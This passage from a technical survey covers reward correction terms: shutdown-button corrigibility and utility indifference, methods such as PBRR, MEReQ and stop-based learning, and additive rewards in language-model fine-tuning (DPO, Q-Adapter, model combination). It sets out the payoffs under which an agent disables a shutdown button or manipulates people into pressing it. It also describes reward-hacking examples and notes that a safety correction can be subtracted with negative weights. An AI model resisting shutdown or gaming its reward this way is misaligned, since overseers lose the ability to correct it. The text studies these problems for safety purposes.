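*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a simple version in which the correction is a shutdown button. It proves that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some reward to prevent people from pressing the button, and if the reward is too high, the agent will give up some to have it pressed. For example, suppose an agent expects a reward of 20 if nobody stops it, there is an even chance that someone will press the button, and interfering in either direction always works but reduces the agent's reward by 2. The agent will prevent the press if the reward for shutting down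 is below 16, and will have the button pressed if that reward is above 24.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Get someone to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 18 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| 40 | 30 | 18 | 38 |

The agent's payoff is 20 if nobody presses the button. If its payoff when someone presses the button is 5, it disables the button. If that payoff is 40, it tries to get someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Armstrong's term adds 15 to the payoff of 5, so the agent gets 20 either way and leaves the button alone.

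The 15 comes from the agent's expectations, not from anything that happens in the run. If the agent later finds a way to earn 50 when nobody stops it, a fixed payoff of 20 is too low, because leaving the button alone is then worth 35 and disabling it is worth 48. The designer therefore can't assign a fixed number to the event "someone presses the button". As with modal tasks, the right number depends on what the agent could otherwise have done.

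Armstrong identified several practical problems. If the agent becomes certain that the correction will happen, the formula for the term divides zero by zero. He therefore preferred to tie the correction to a random event the agent can't predict, such as a quantum measurement. People would also struggle to sort possible futures into the groups the formula needs, and leaving this to the agent could be dangerous. An agent that rewrites its own goals might keep the term but undermine its purpose, for example by placing more value on defection in situations the term doesn't cover.

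Soares and colleagues are more sceptical of ordinary penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. An agent whose goals conflict with its programmers' still benefits from misleading them, so a penalty for deception encourages it to look for methods that the definition of deception misses. They think it is a mistake to build a system that searches for such methods, even if the programmers expect the search to fail. They compare the approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heater.

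"Corrigibility" describes indifference as more promising because it removes the agent's incentive to interfere with shutdown, but concludes that no proposal had yet met all of the paper's requirements. Those requirements include that an agent repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and ensure that any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands. An agent that is merely indifferent to shutdown has no reason to spend effort on either.

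## Can the term be learned from human feedback?

An algorithm can learn a correction term from people who compare two runs of the agent, take over its controls or press a stop button. This is useful when a designer can recognise bad behaviour but can't write down a penalty for it. Feedback from people is slow and expensive to collect, so the case for learning a correction depends on it needing less feedback than learning a whole reward.

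### When a correction needs less data

Suppose an environment has 1,000 kinds of step and the base reward is wrong about three of them. An algorithm that learns the whole reward needs evidence about every kind of step that matters to the task, while one that learns the correction needs evidence about only those three but has to find them. Training draws the agent to steps that the base reward rates too highly, so people see those mistakes, but the agent avoids steps rated too low, so those mistakes stay hidden.

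Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate both cases with an agent that makes a single choice. The table uses their examples with different numbers. The agent initially takes A, and a separate reference policy always takes C.

| Option | Base reward | True reward, first case | True reward, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A person who compares A with C prefers C, so the algorithm lowers the reward for A to below 3. After this single comparison, the agent takes D, the best option in the first case. If the algorithm compared random pairs instead, it would need two comparisons on average to get one that included A. With 100 options, it would need 50.

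In the second case, B is the best option, but the agent still ends up with D. The person prefers D to C, the base reward is also higher for D than for C, and the agent has no reason to try B.

Starting from a base reward also does not help if that reward contains no information about the task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a random neural network as the base reward, their method did not reach near-optimal behaviour even in a small gridworld. They recommend learning the whole reward from scratch in such cases.

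### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) starts with a correction term of zero. It trains a policy on the base reward plus the current correction, then records runs of that policy and of the reference policy. For each pair of runs, one from each policy, a person says which is better. PBRR then fits a new correction term to all the comparisons so far and trains the policy again.

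The reference policy can be crude, such as a set of hand-written rules or an imitation of a few demonstrations. The agent receives no penalty for deviating from it, because the person uses the reference policy's runs only as a comparison.

The ordinary way to fit a reward to comparisons assumes that a person prefers one run to another with probability $\sigma$(difference in return), the same formula as in the reward models described earlier. The preference loss is low when the reward gives a high probability to the choices people actually made. PBRR adds two parts to it:

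$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{base}} + c) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[c(\tau_1)^2 + c(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[c(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big].$$

Here $c(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of the correction term along run $\tau$. The first average covers pairs of runs that the base reward and the person rank the same way, and it keeps the correction near zero on both runs. The second covers pairs that the two rank differently, and it keeps the correction near zero on the run the person preferred.

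For example, suppose the base reward gives 5 to a run in which cars block a motorway ramp and 2 to a run that a person prefers. Adding 4 to the preferred run's reward fits the comparison as well as subtracting 4 from the other run's reward, because the preference loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The last part of the loss is smaller for the subtraction, so the total loss is too.

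This choice suits base rewards that are too generous, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say covers most known examples of reward hacking. They set each weight $\lambda$ to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the base reward ranks correctly. Both weights shrink as comparisons accumulate, so the data can eventually override the assumption.

The ordinary loss caused a problem in a gridworld where the agent has to water tomatoes. The reference policy watered only three of them, but people would still prefer its runs to the agent's early ones. Minimizing the ordinary loss therefore raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the agent copied it and did not look for the other tomatoes.

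### What the theory guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a regret bound for a version of PBRR that explores more deliberately. Regret is the total return that the compared policies lose relative to the best policy. This version keeps a set of policies that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far. It compares the agent's policy with the reference policy only if both are in the set and the comparison would be informative enough. Otherwise it compares the two policies in the set whose difference is most uncertain.

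If the dynamics are known, regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$C_1\, d\sqrt{T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and other constants. Here $d$ is the number of features and $C_1$, which is at least 1, sets how much less informative than the best available pair the comparison with the reference policy may be. A hundred times as many rounds would cut the bound on the average loss per round to a tenth.

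The proof assumes that the return of a run is a weighted sum of known features and that people's choices follow the preference model exactly. The bound matches that of an earlier method with no base reward, except for the factor $C_1$, so it doesn't show that starting from a base reward saves data.

The bound also doesn't cover the version they tested on their main tasks, which uses neural networks and always compares the agent with the reference policy. For that version they prove only that the agent's policy, once it stops changing, is at least as good as the reference policy. This weaker result assumes that people compare every pair of runs without error, judging each run by how far its actions fell short of optimal ones, and that the corrected reward agrees with every answer. The agent in the second case above meets this standard, because D is better than C, but it still misses B.

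### Tests in four simulations

The main tests used four tasks in which training on the base reward leads to bad behaviour.

| Task | Behaviour under the base reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple controller | 1,521 |
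| Traffic | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a simulated driver | 361 |
| Tomato gridworld | Stays at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | Waters some of the tomatoes | 361 |

A program generated all the preferences from the true reward, using the same preference model that PBRR assumes. Real people might answer less consistently, and few would want to compare thousands of pandemic strategies.

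After two rounds, PBRR beat every alternative in three tasks and matched the best one in traffic. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every task, and it always outperformed its reference policy. These results are averages over only three random seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more seeds, though for fewer rounds in most tasks. With nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round, except in traffic.

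One alternative learned the whole reward from comparisons, and its performance fluctuated as it received more data. After 1,800 comparisons in the gridworld, it had learned to reward the agent for entering any square with a tomato, so the agent stayed on one such square, even though the true reward counts only the first visit. Another kept the base reward and penalised the agent for moving away from the reference policy. This also worked poorly, because the reference policies were not good enough.

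Both the new loss and the comparisons with the reference policy contributed to PBRR's results. With the ordinary loss, PBRR was less stable and earned less reward in all four tasks. Other methods that used the new loss but chose their comparisons differently needed more data than PBRR in every task except traffic. Removing just one of the loss's two added parts made a difference only in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Removing the part for correctly ranked pairs did more harm in the pandemic task, and removing the part for preferred runs did more harm in the insulin task.

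PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy. It also worked with base rewards that were too harsh. When the gridworld's base reward penalised three of the tomatoes, PBRR needed more comparisons but still got close to the best behaviour.

The insulin task exposed a more serious weakness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the finished rewards, and the policies did well at first. Longer training improved results in the pandemic task and did no harm in the traffic task, but in the insulin task it eventually made the patient's outcomes worse. The researchers suggest training for only as many steps as the repair process used. People had compared only runs from policies trained for that long, so longer training could presumably lead a policy to other behaviour that the reward overrates. A designer without access to the true reward would have trouble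 noticing when the decline began.

### The ordinary loss with a bounded correction

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) use the ordinary preference loss to learn a correction term for robots. They limit the term to between −1 and 1 at each step and give the base reward as an input to the network that computes it. People compare short clips of the current policy's behavior instead of whole runs, and the method uses no reference policy.

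The method was tested on eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each. The base reward was either a hand-written formula, code from the language model GPT-5 or a reward inferred from demonstrations. With all three kinds, the robots generally learned faster than with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. In a button-pressing task, the robot reached 100 per cent success when a correction was added to the reward inferred from demonstrations, but never exceeded about 20 per cent when that reward was instead trained further on comparisons.

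The robot still reached 100 per cent when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written reward. The network receives the base reward as an input, so it can learn to subtract it. But the correction can lower a reward by at most 1, so a harmful step with a base reward of 3 still gets at least 2. Cao and colleagues rescale large base rewards to reduce this risk.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the method did poorly in the tomato gridworld. The agent headed for the sprinkler in every run, and the simulated person preferred the runs in which it passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward for those few tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the robot tasks were easier because the base reward led the robot towards its goal. This can't be the whole explanation, since the method also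 worked in those tasks when the base reward was reversed.

A base reward also helped when some of the feedback was wrong. With 10 per cent of the answers wrong, the button-pressing robot succeeded 99 per cent of the time with a hand-written base reward and 16 per cent without one. With 15 per cent wrong, those rates fell to 46 and 2 per cent.

Five volunteers gave feedback in a window-opening test with a budget of 400 comparisons, and the robot again learned faster than with PEBBLE. But the volunteers were shown each clip's total reward as a guide, so the test doesn't measure how well the method works with people's unaided judgement.

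### Learning from a person who takes over

Someone who takes the controls shows the agent what to do instead, which a comparison doesn't. *MEReQ* assumes that this person's reward is the base reward plus a weighted sum of features, and it estimates only the added weights. Each update moves the weights in the direction

$$\text{features of the person's steps} - \text{features the current policy would produce}.$$

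The algorithm doesn't need the base reward for this, because it can run the current policy in a simulator and count the features. It then updates the policy with residual Q-learning and repeats the process.

In a motorway task, the base reward gives up to 0.4 for speed and subtracts 0.5 for a collision. The simulated expert's reward adds 0.5 times the lane position, which is 1 in the right lane, 0.5 in the middle and 0 on the left. If the policy spends equal time in each lane, its average lane position is 0.5, while an expert who always keeps right averages 1, so the algorithm increases the weight on lane position. The difference shrinks as the car learns to keep right, and the algorithm stops updating the weight once the difference is small enough.

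The method also treats the early part of each stretch without an intervention as behaviour the person approves of, which makes learning steadier once interventions become rare.

The table shows how many steps of expert control each method needed before the expert was in control less than 5 per cent of the time. In the second task, a robot arm pushes a wine bottle, and the correction favours pushing near the bottle's base.

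| Task and expert | *MEReQ* | Learning the whole reward, from the base policy | Learning the whole reward, from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, simulated | 2,252 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, simulated | 2,342 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Motorway, human | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human | 423 | 564 | 879 |

The advantage is clearest on the motorway. In the simulated bottle task, the uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, and the human figures come from only three trials per method.

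Some of the saving may also come from extra information, because the designer tells *MEReQ* which features the correction may use. Each of these tasks needs only one, whereas learning the whole reward means estimating three weights for the motorway task and four for the bottle task. A designer who didn't know which feature was missing could not provide this information.

### Learning from emergency stops

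Pressing a stop button takes less effort than driving the car, but it signals only that something was wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a reward of −1 to the step that triggered a stop and 0 to every other step, and uses residual Q-learning to add this reward to the one implied by the base policy. A temperature of 0.25 divides the weight of an action that always triggers a stop by $e^4$, or about 55.

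An agent that learns only to avoid being stopped may not do its job. In the made-up example below, a person stops a spacecraft whenever it comes down too fast. The last two columns use a temperature of 0.25.

| Behaviour | Triggers a stop | Base policy | Avoiding stops only | Base policy plus stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lands hard | Yes | 60% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Lands gently | No | 30% | 49.5% | 73.0% |
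| Stays in the air | No | 10% | 49.5% | 24.3% |

Landing gently and staying in the air both avoid stops, so the stops give the agent no reason to prefer either. The base policy lands gently three times as often as it stays in the air, and the corrected policy keeps that ratio.

Pronovost and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulated lander. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground, while one trained with their method learned to land. They prove that as the penalty for leaving the base policy approaches zero, their agent behaves as if its reward were the base policy's log-probability and it were restricted to behaviour that never triggers a stop. Without a base policy, that reward is zero, so the agent acts as randomly as it can while avoiding stops.

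How much this matters depends on how informative the stops are. Pronovost and colleagues measure informativeness by the largest difference in true return between two policies that both avoid stops as far as possible. If a person stops the agent whenever it departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids every stop, so the difference is zero. If the person steps in only to prevent one particular accident, many bad policies avoid stops too.

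A simulated expert stopped the agent when an action's value fell more than a set threshold below the best available. The lander task used thresholds of 1, 3 and 5. Learning from stops alone worked well with a strict expert and got worse as the expert became more tolerant. The paper's method improved on the base policy across the range, and its advantage was largest when the stops were uninformative and the base policy was good.

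It also coped better with unreliable stops. The table gives the share of successful landings.

| Stops | Stops only | Base policy plus stops |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 62% | 99% |
| 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| Expert misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| 95% chance of a false stop in each good run | 38% | 85% |
| 99% chance of a false stop in each good run | 59% | 61% |

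False stops do more damage than missed ones because they cut runs short, so the agent sees little of what happens later.

The base policy helps only if it contains information that the stops don't. Pronovost and colleagues trained one base policy purely to avoid stops, and it landed in nearly half of its runs. Adding the same stops to that policy made no real difference, as their theory predicts.

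If training treats a stop as the end of the run, the agent loses all later reward as well as the 1-point penalty. In one test, this made the success rate collapse even with no penalty for stops. Training therefore has to value the state after a stop as if the run had continued.

In the other adjustment, Pronovost and colleagues replaced the base policy's probabilities, which made training unstable, with a bell curve of fixed width around the base policy's chosen action. In effect, this penalizes the agent for the squared distance from that action. The fixed width probably did less harm here than in the tests of residual policy gradient, perhaps because the stops show where mistakes are serious. All the experts in these tests were simulated.

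### Corrections that the agent makes itself

An agent with some labelled examples of success can also infer that its reward is probably wrong before anyone gives it feedback. After training, it compares the situations in which it earns a high reward with those examples. If a simple classifier can easily tell them apart, the agent has either found a new way to succeed or exploited a mistake in its reward.

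In the tomato gridworld, for example, the labelled examples might show the agent visiting tomatoes, while in all of its own high-reward situations it is standing at the sprinkler. The agent could ask a person whether standing at the sprinkler counts as success. Or it could learn a second reward that treats those situations as failures, and choose behaviour that does well under both rewards, for instance by maximising the lower of the two. The difference between the second reward and the first is a correction term that the agent has learned without a person supplying it.

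This caution might make an agent give up a better way it has found to do its job. Treating suspicious situations as failures also removes only the mistakes the agent has already exploited. If a score display changed at every success in the labelled examples, the second reward could still depend on the display instead of the success. To separate the two, someone would have to add examples in which the agent succeeds and the display stays the same.

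## Does fine-tuning a language model add a reward to an existing one?

If training reaches the best possible policy, fine-tuning with a KL penalty adds the new reward to the one implied by the reference model's probabilities. In that case, the log-probabilities of whole answers also add, but those of single tokens usually don't. This is a problem for the methods of combining tuned models that need the least compute, because they work one token at a time.

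### The implied reward

Developers often fine-tune a language model on a reward $r(x,y)$ for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. Writing out the KL divergence and regrouping the terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big] + \alpha H(\pi),$$

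where $H$ is the policy's entropy. The right side is the objective of an entropy-regularised agent with two rewards, the new one and $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The second takes the place of the base reward, as it did for the robots that learned by residual policy gradient. Wang and colleagues, who developed that method, apply the same reading to language models. They suppose that people's writing follows a distribution proportional to the exponential of some reward, and that the reference model has learned this distribution. Fine-tuning then maximises the writers' reward plus the new one.

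The regrouping requires no assumption about people, because any set of nonzero probabilities is the exponential of some reward. An implied reward therefore always exists, but it may not describe what anyone wants. It measures how often people write something, which is only loosely related to how much they value it. For example, if a misconception appears in the training text five times as often as the truth, the implied reward for repeating the misconception is $\alpha \ln 5$ higher than for stating the truth.

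Its size also depends on the developer's choice of $\alpha$. Suppose the reference model is 1,000 times less likely to give one answer than another. The gap in implied reward between the two answers is 0.69 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 6.9 at $\alpha = 1$. A new reward of 1 for the rarer answer therefore makes it the more likely one at $\alpha = 0.1$ but not at $\alpha = 1$.

The algebra also describes an optimum that training may never reach. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a billion attempts, and the new reward scores it 3 points above every other answer. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the reward multiplies its odds by at least $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion, so the optimal model gives that answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But training that samples answers from the model and rewards the good ones will probably never sample this one, so in practice the answer is like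 one with probability zero.

### Recovering the added term from two models

At the optimum, the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\alpha)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \alpha \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the log-ratio term again, with a constant for each prompt. Anyone who has both models can therefore calculate how much more reward one answer received than another.

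*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds a training method, DPO, on this relation. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the derivation substitutes the formula for $r$ into the usual model of human choices, $\sigma$(difference in reward). Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big),$$

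where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The developer can train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that the log-ratio is the total reward minus the implied one, so what DPO learns is a correction term.

The earlier example had three answers with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose people prefer the second and third answers to the first six times in seven, and split evenly between the second and third. At temperature 1, the best fit raises the log-ratios of the second and third answers by ln 6 relative to the first. The probabilities become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same as when the designer put a penalty of ln 6 on the first answer.

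That result depends on comparisons that involve all three answers. If people compare only the first and second, the loss doesn't constrain the third answer's probability. Probabilities of 0.03, 0.09 and 0.88 fit the data just as well as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, because the second answer is three times as likely as the first in both. A developer who trains a separate reward model has to give the third answer some reward, and the KL penalty then determines its probability. If everyone prefers the second answer to the first, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so no finite correction is the best fit. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well the method generalises beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward model.

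### Adding a second correction

Suppose the designer now wants the third answer to be more common and fine-tunes the corrected model with a bonus of ln 2 for it. With the corrected model as the reference and the temperature still at 1, the bonus doubles the third answer's weight. The weights are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.167, 0.5 and 0.333.

The order of the two corrections does not affect the final probabilities. If the designer applies the bonus first, the probabilities go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. The penalty of ln 6 on the first answer then changes them to 0.167, 0.5 and 0.333. Training once on the sum of the two corrections gives the same final probabilities.

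For this to work, each round has to use the previous round's model as its reference. If the designer used the original reference for the second round and trained only on the bonus, the model would end up at 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182, without the first correction. Each round also adds its reward divided by its own temperature, so a second round at temperature 0.5 would count the bonus twice and give 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5.

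### Q-Adapter

A developer who downloads a tuned model usually has neither the reward it was tuned for nor a reward for the new purpose, only comparisons between answers. *Q-Adapter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies residual Q-learning to this case, but learns the residual action value $Q_R$ from the comparisons instead of from a known correction term.

This is possible because the residual equation also works backwards. In text generation the next state is simply the text so far plus the new token, so Li and colleagues can write the correction term as

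$$c(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) - \gamma\,\alpha_{\text{new}} \log \sum_{a'} \exp\Big(\frac{Q_R(s',a') + w\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a'|s')}{\alpha_{\text{new}}}\Big).$$

For a given base model, each $Q_R$ corresponds to exactly one correction term $c$. The training procedure sums $c$ over the tokens of each answer, puts the totals into the same model of human choices and adjusts $Q_R$ to fit. A small penalty on the squared size of $c$ keeps it from growing without limit. The base model stays frozen, and an adapter, a small set of added weights, computes $Q_R$. The system runs the base model with and without the adapter to choose each token.

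Q-Adapter and DPO both add a reward to the base model's implied one. Their losses are identical if $w = 1$, the temperatures are equal, there is no discount and Q-Adapter's extra penalty is dropped. The soft maxima then cancel from one token to the next, as potentials do, leaving only the prompt's, which cancels when the two answers are compared because they share the prompt. Differences between the two methods in practice must therefore come from the weights, the discount, the extra penalty or the way the adapter represents the correction.

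Li and colleagues argue that freezing the base model prevents forgetting. The KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so an ordinary tuned model can lose abilities that those prompts don't exercise. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with preference data from academic writing, business, entertainment and literature. In the table, "replay" means mixing the base model's own answers into the training data, and PPO is a standard policy-gradient method, used here with a KL penalty. The figures are percentages averaged over the four domains. GPT-4o judged the answers in the last column, with an adjustment for its preference for long answers.

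| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8k) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Wins against supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.7 | 84.5 | 79.2 | – |
| Q-Adapter | 66.6 | 77.9 | 69.1 | 57.9 |
| Replay | 64.8 | 76.3 | 65.3 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 73.9 | 63.6 | 51.3 |
| PPO | 62.1 | 62.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 72.9 | 62.4 | – |

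Q-Adapter forgot least and had the highest win rate in every domain. But it still lost more than 6 points in maths and 10 in following instructions, so freezing the base model does not necessarily preserve its abilities. PPO's averages are low mainly because its training went badly wrong in the business domain, where its maths score fell to 23, compared with an average of 75 in the other three domains.

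In another test, Li and colleagues first used DPO to make a model more helpful, then corrected it with data on harmlessness. Q-Adapter and replay did comparably well on both qualities, and a second round of DPO did less well. Raising the weight on the base model's log-probabilities from 0.001 to 0.03 generally preserved more of its helpfulness, as the theory predicts, but training became unstable at 0.1. Li and colleagues note that the derivation assumes a base model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that they tried only one round of correction, although in principle a developer could stack several adapters.

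### Changing the size of a correction

The log-ratio between a tuned model and its reference also allows a developer to make a correction stronger or weaker without training again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, multiply it by a number $\lambda$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

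Training at temperature $\alpha/\lambda$ would have produced this model. With $\lambda = 2$, the probabilities of the three answers change from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.04, 0.72 and 0.24, the same as with the penalty of ln 6 at temperature 0.5.

The formula applies to whole answers, but there are too many possible answers to add up their weights and rescale them. Liu and colleagues therefore apply it to each next token. They run both models and mix their logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities, giving weight $\lambda$ to the tuned model and $1 - \lambda$ to the reference. This doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

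They checked the approximation against models retrained at other temperatures. In a summarising task that rewarded only answers of 40 to 50 tokens, both kinds of model earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. In a more realistic task, summarising Reddit posts, another language model judged the results for $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10. The approximation generally agreed with retraining, even for $\lambda$ above 1, and both showed that the original KL penalty had been too strong.

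Very large values of $\lambda$ made the text worse. A model that had to restate a list of arguments in prose invented claims when $\lambda$ was close to zero, did well at 2, and at 5 copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. The approximation may not be the cause, because a larger $\lambda$ also amplifies any mistake in the reward. For instance, in the task that rewarded length, a model could earn full marks by copying the original text and cutting it off at the right place, and the quality of the summaries fell as the reward for length rose.

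### Why next-token probabilities do not add

In this example, answers are two tokens long. The first token is X or Y. The second is g or r after X, and y after Y. One reward favours g, another favours r, and both equal 0.75 for Yy. The temperature is 0.25.

| Answer | Reference | First reward | Second reward | Tuned on first reward | Tuned on second reward | Tuned on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
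| Xg | 25% | 1 | 0 | 57% | 1% | 6% |
| Xr | 25% | 0 | 1 | 1% | 57% | 6% |
| Yy | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 42% | 42% | 88% |

A developer with the two separately tuned models can compute the last column without training another model. For each whole answer, they multiply the two tuned models' probabilities and divide by the reference model's probability, then rescale the results to sum to 1. The division keeps the reference model's implied reward from being counted twice.

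Multiplying, dividing and rescaling token by token gives a different result. Each tuned model starts with X 58 per cent of the time and Y 42 per cent, while the reference splits evenly. The combined model then starts with Y only 34 per cent of the time, when it should do so 88 per cent of the time. Each tuned model starts with X more often because of an ending that the other model almost never writes. Every response that starts with X has a total reward of 1, compared with 1.5 for Yy.

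Strengthening a single correction causes a similar problem. If the developer doubles the first reward, the exact solution starts with Y 21 per cent of the time. The token-by-token rule again gives 34 per cent, because the two tuned models have identical probabilities for the first token. Those probabilities aren't enough to distinguish doubling one reward from adding a conflicting one.

*PoEM* (2026) gives the exact relation between the two calculations. At each step, the combined weights of the possible next tokens add up to a total, which the token-by-token rule discards when it rescales them. The exact probability of a whole answer is its token-by-token probability multiplied by all the totals along the way, then rescaled at the end. After X, the total is only 0.07, because the two models disagree about what comes next, and after Y it is 1. Multiplying the probability of the X answers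 by 0.07 raises Y's share from 34 to 88 per cent. Divergence correction adjusts the agent's action values for later disagreement in the same way.

It is less clear how much this matters for real language models. *PoEM* tested three combined rewards at two strengths, with 64 answers to each of 16 prompts. The exact formula and the token-by-token rule gave different distributions, but reweighting the answers to match the exact formula barely changed their combined reward. In all six settings, the exact formula was also further than the token-by-token rule from the target it was meant to predict. Trained models are not exact optima, so combining them exactly may not better predict the result of training on the summed reward. The answers were 96 tokens long, and the result could be different for rewards that conflict only late in a long answer.

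### Combining several tuned models

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines models using weights that add up to 1. With a KL penalty, the combined probability is proportional to the product of the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Users can then change the balance between, say, helpfulness and harmlessness without training a new model.

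They prove that not every penalty allows this. Their theorem covers penalties of the form

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[f\Big(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)\Big],$$

which includes the KL penalty as the case $f(u) = u \log u$. To permit combination, $f$ must be what they call a barrier function, which means roughly that it gets infinitely steep as an answer's probability approaches zero. Every answer then keeps some probability, however small, and that probability shows how much reward the answer received. If $f$ is not a barrier function, any method that uses only the models can fall short of the best combined reward by an arbitrarily large amount. The chi-squared and total variation penalties fail this test.

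Their example has no penalty. The first model always gives answer 1, which scores 1 on its own reward and −1 on the second model's reward. The second model always gives answer 2, which scores 1 on its own reward and −1 on the first model's. Of the two remaining answers, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. The 0.5 answer is the best compromise, but neither model ever gives either of the remaining answers, so the models contain no information about which one is better.

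When the barrier function $f$ is smooth and strongly convex, the values to average are $f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. For the KL penalty, $f'$ is a logarithm plus a constant, so log-probabilities add. Under other penalties the rewards still add, but adding log-probabilities would give the wrong policy.

Shi and colleagues also show that when the separate models are not quite optimal, the loss is bounded in proportion to the largest error in any answer's log-probability. Keeping this error small is hard for long answers, since an error of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. The theory concerns whole answers, but the method picks the most likely token at each step, which they acknowledge may lower performance. With equal weights in the example above, the method would start with X every time and miss Yy.

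In tests, the method generally did better than averaging the models' parameters, the usual alternative that needs no training. When three rewards for a helpful assistant were weighted equally, the combined reward was 12.8 per cent higher than with averaging. Retraining on the combined reward balanced harmlessness and humour better than the method did. The method also combined three models that differed in size and training.

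| Model | Reasoning (BBH) | Maths (GSM) | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 5.0 | 41.7 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Equal weights | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 0.6 | 45.1 |

Both mixtures were better at reasoning than any single model. But the equal-weight mixture was worse at coding than all three of the models it combined, so a developer can't assume that a mixture's ability will be the average of its component models' abilities. The coding model had also learned from examples rather than from a reward, so "adding rewards" is a less exact description here.

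Weights can also be negative. When Shi and colleagues raised the weight on a model tuned for better answers from 1 to 5 and lowered the weight on a safety-tuned model from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. Subtracting a safety correction is therefore as easy as adding one for anyone with access to the right models.

All of this requires the models to split text into the same tokens. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) removes the requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for strings of bytes, which takes some care because many token sequences can spell the same string. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) uses a trained router to pick one specialist model for each token instead of multiplying all the models' probabilities. The router also adds its own logits to the specialist's, to compensate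 when the specialist is unreliable. These logits correct the policy directly and need not correspond to any reward that a designer chose.

### Moving a correction to another model

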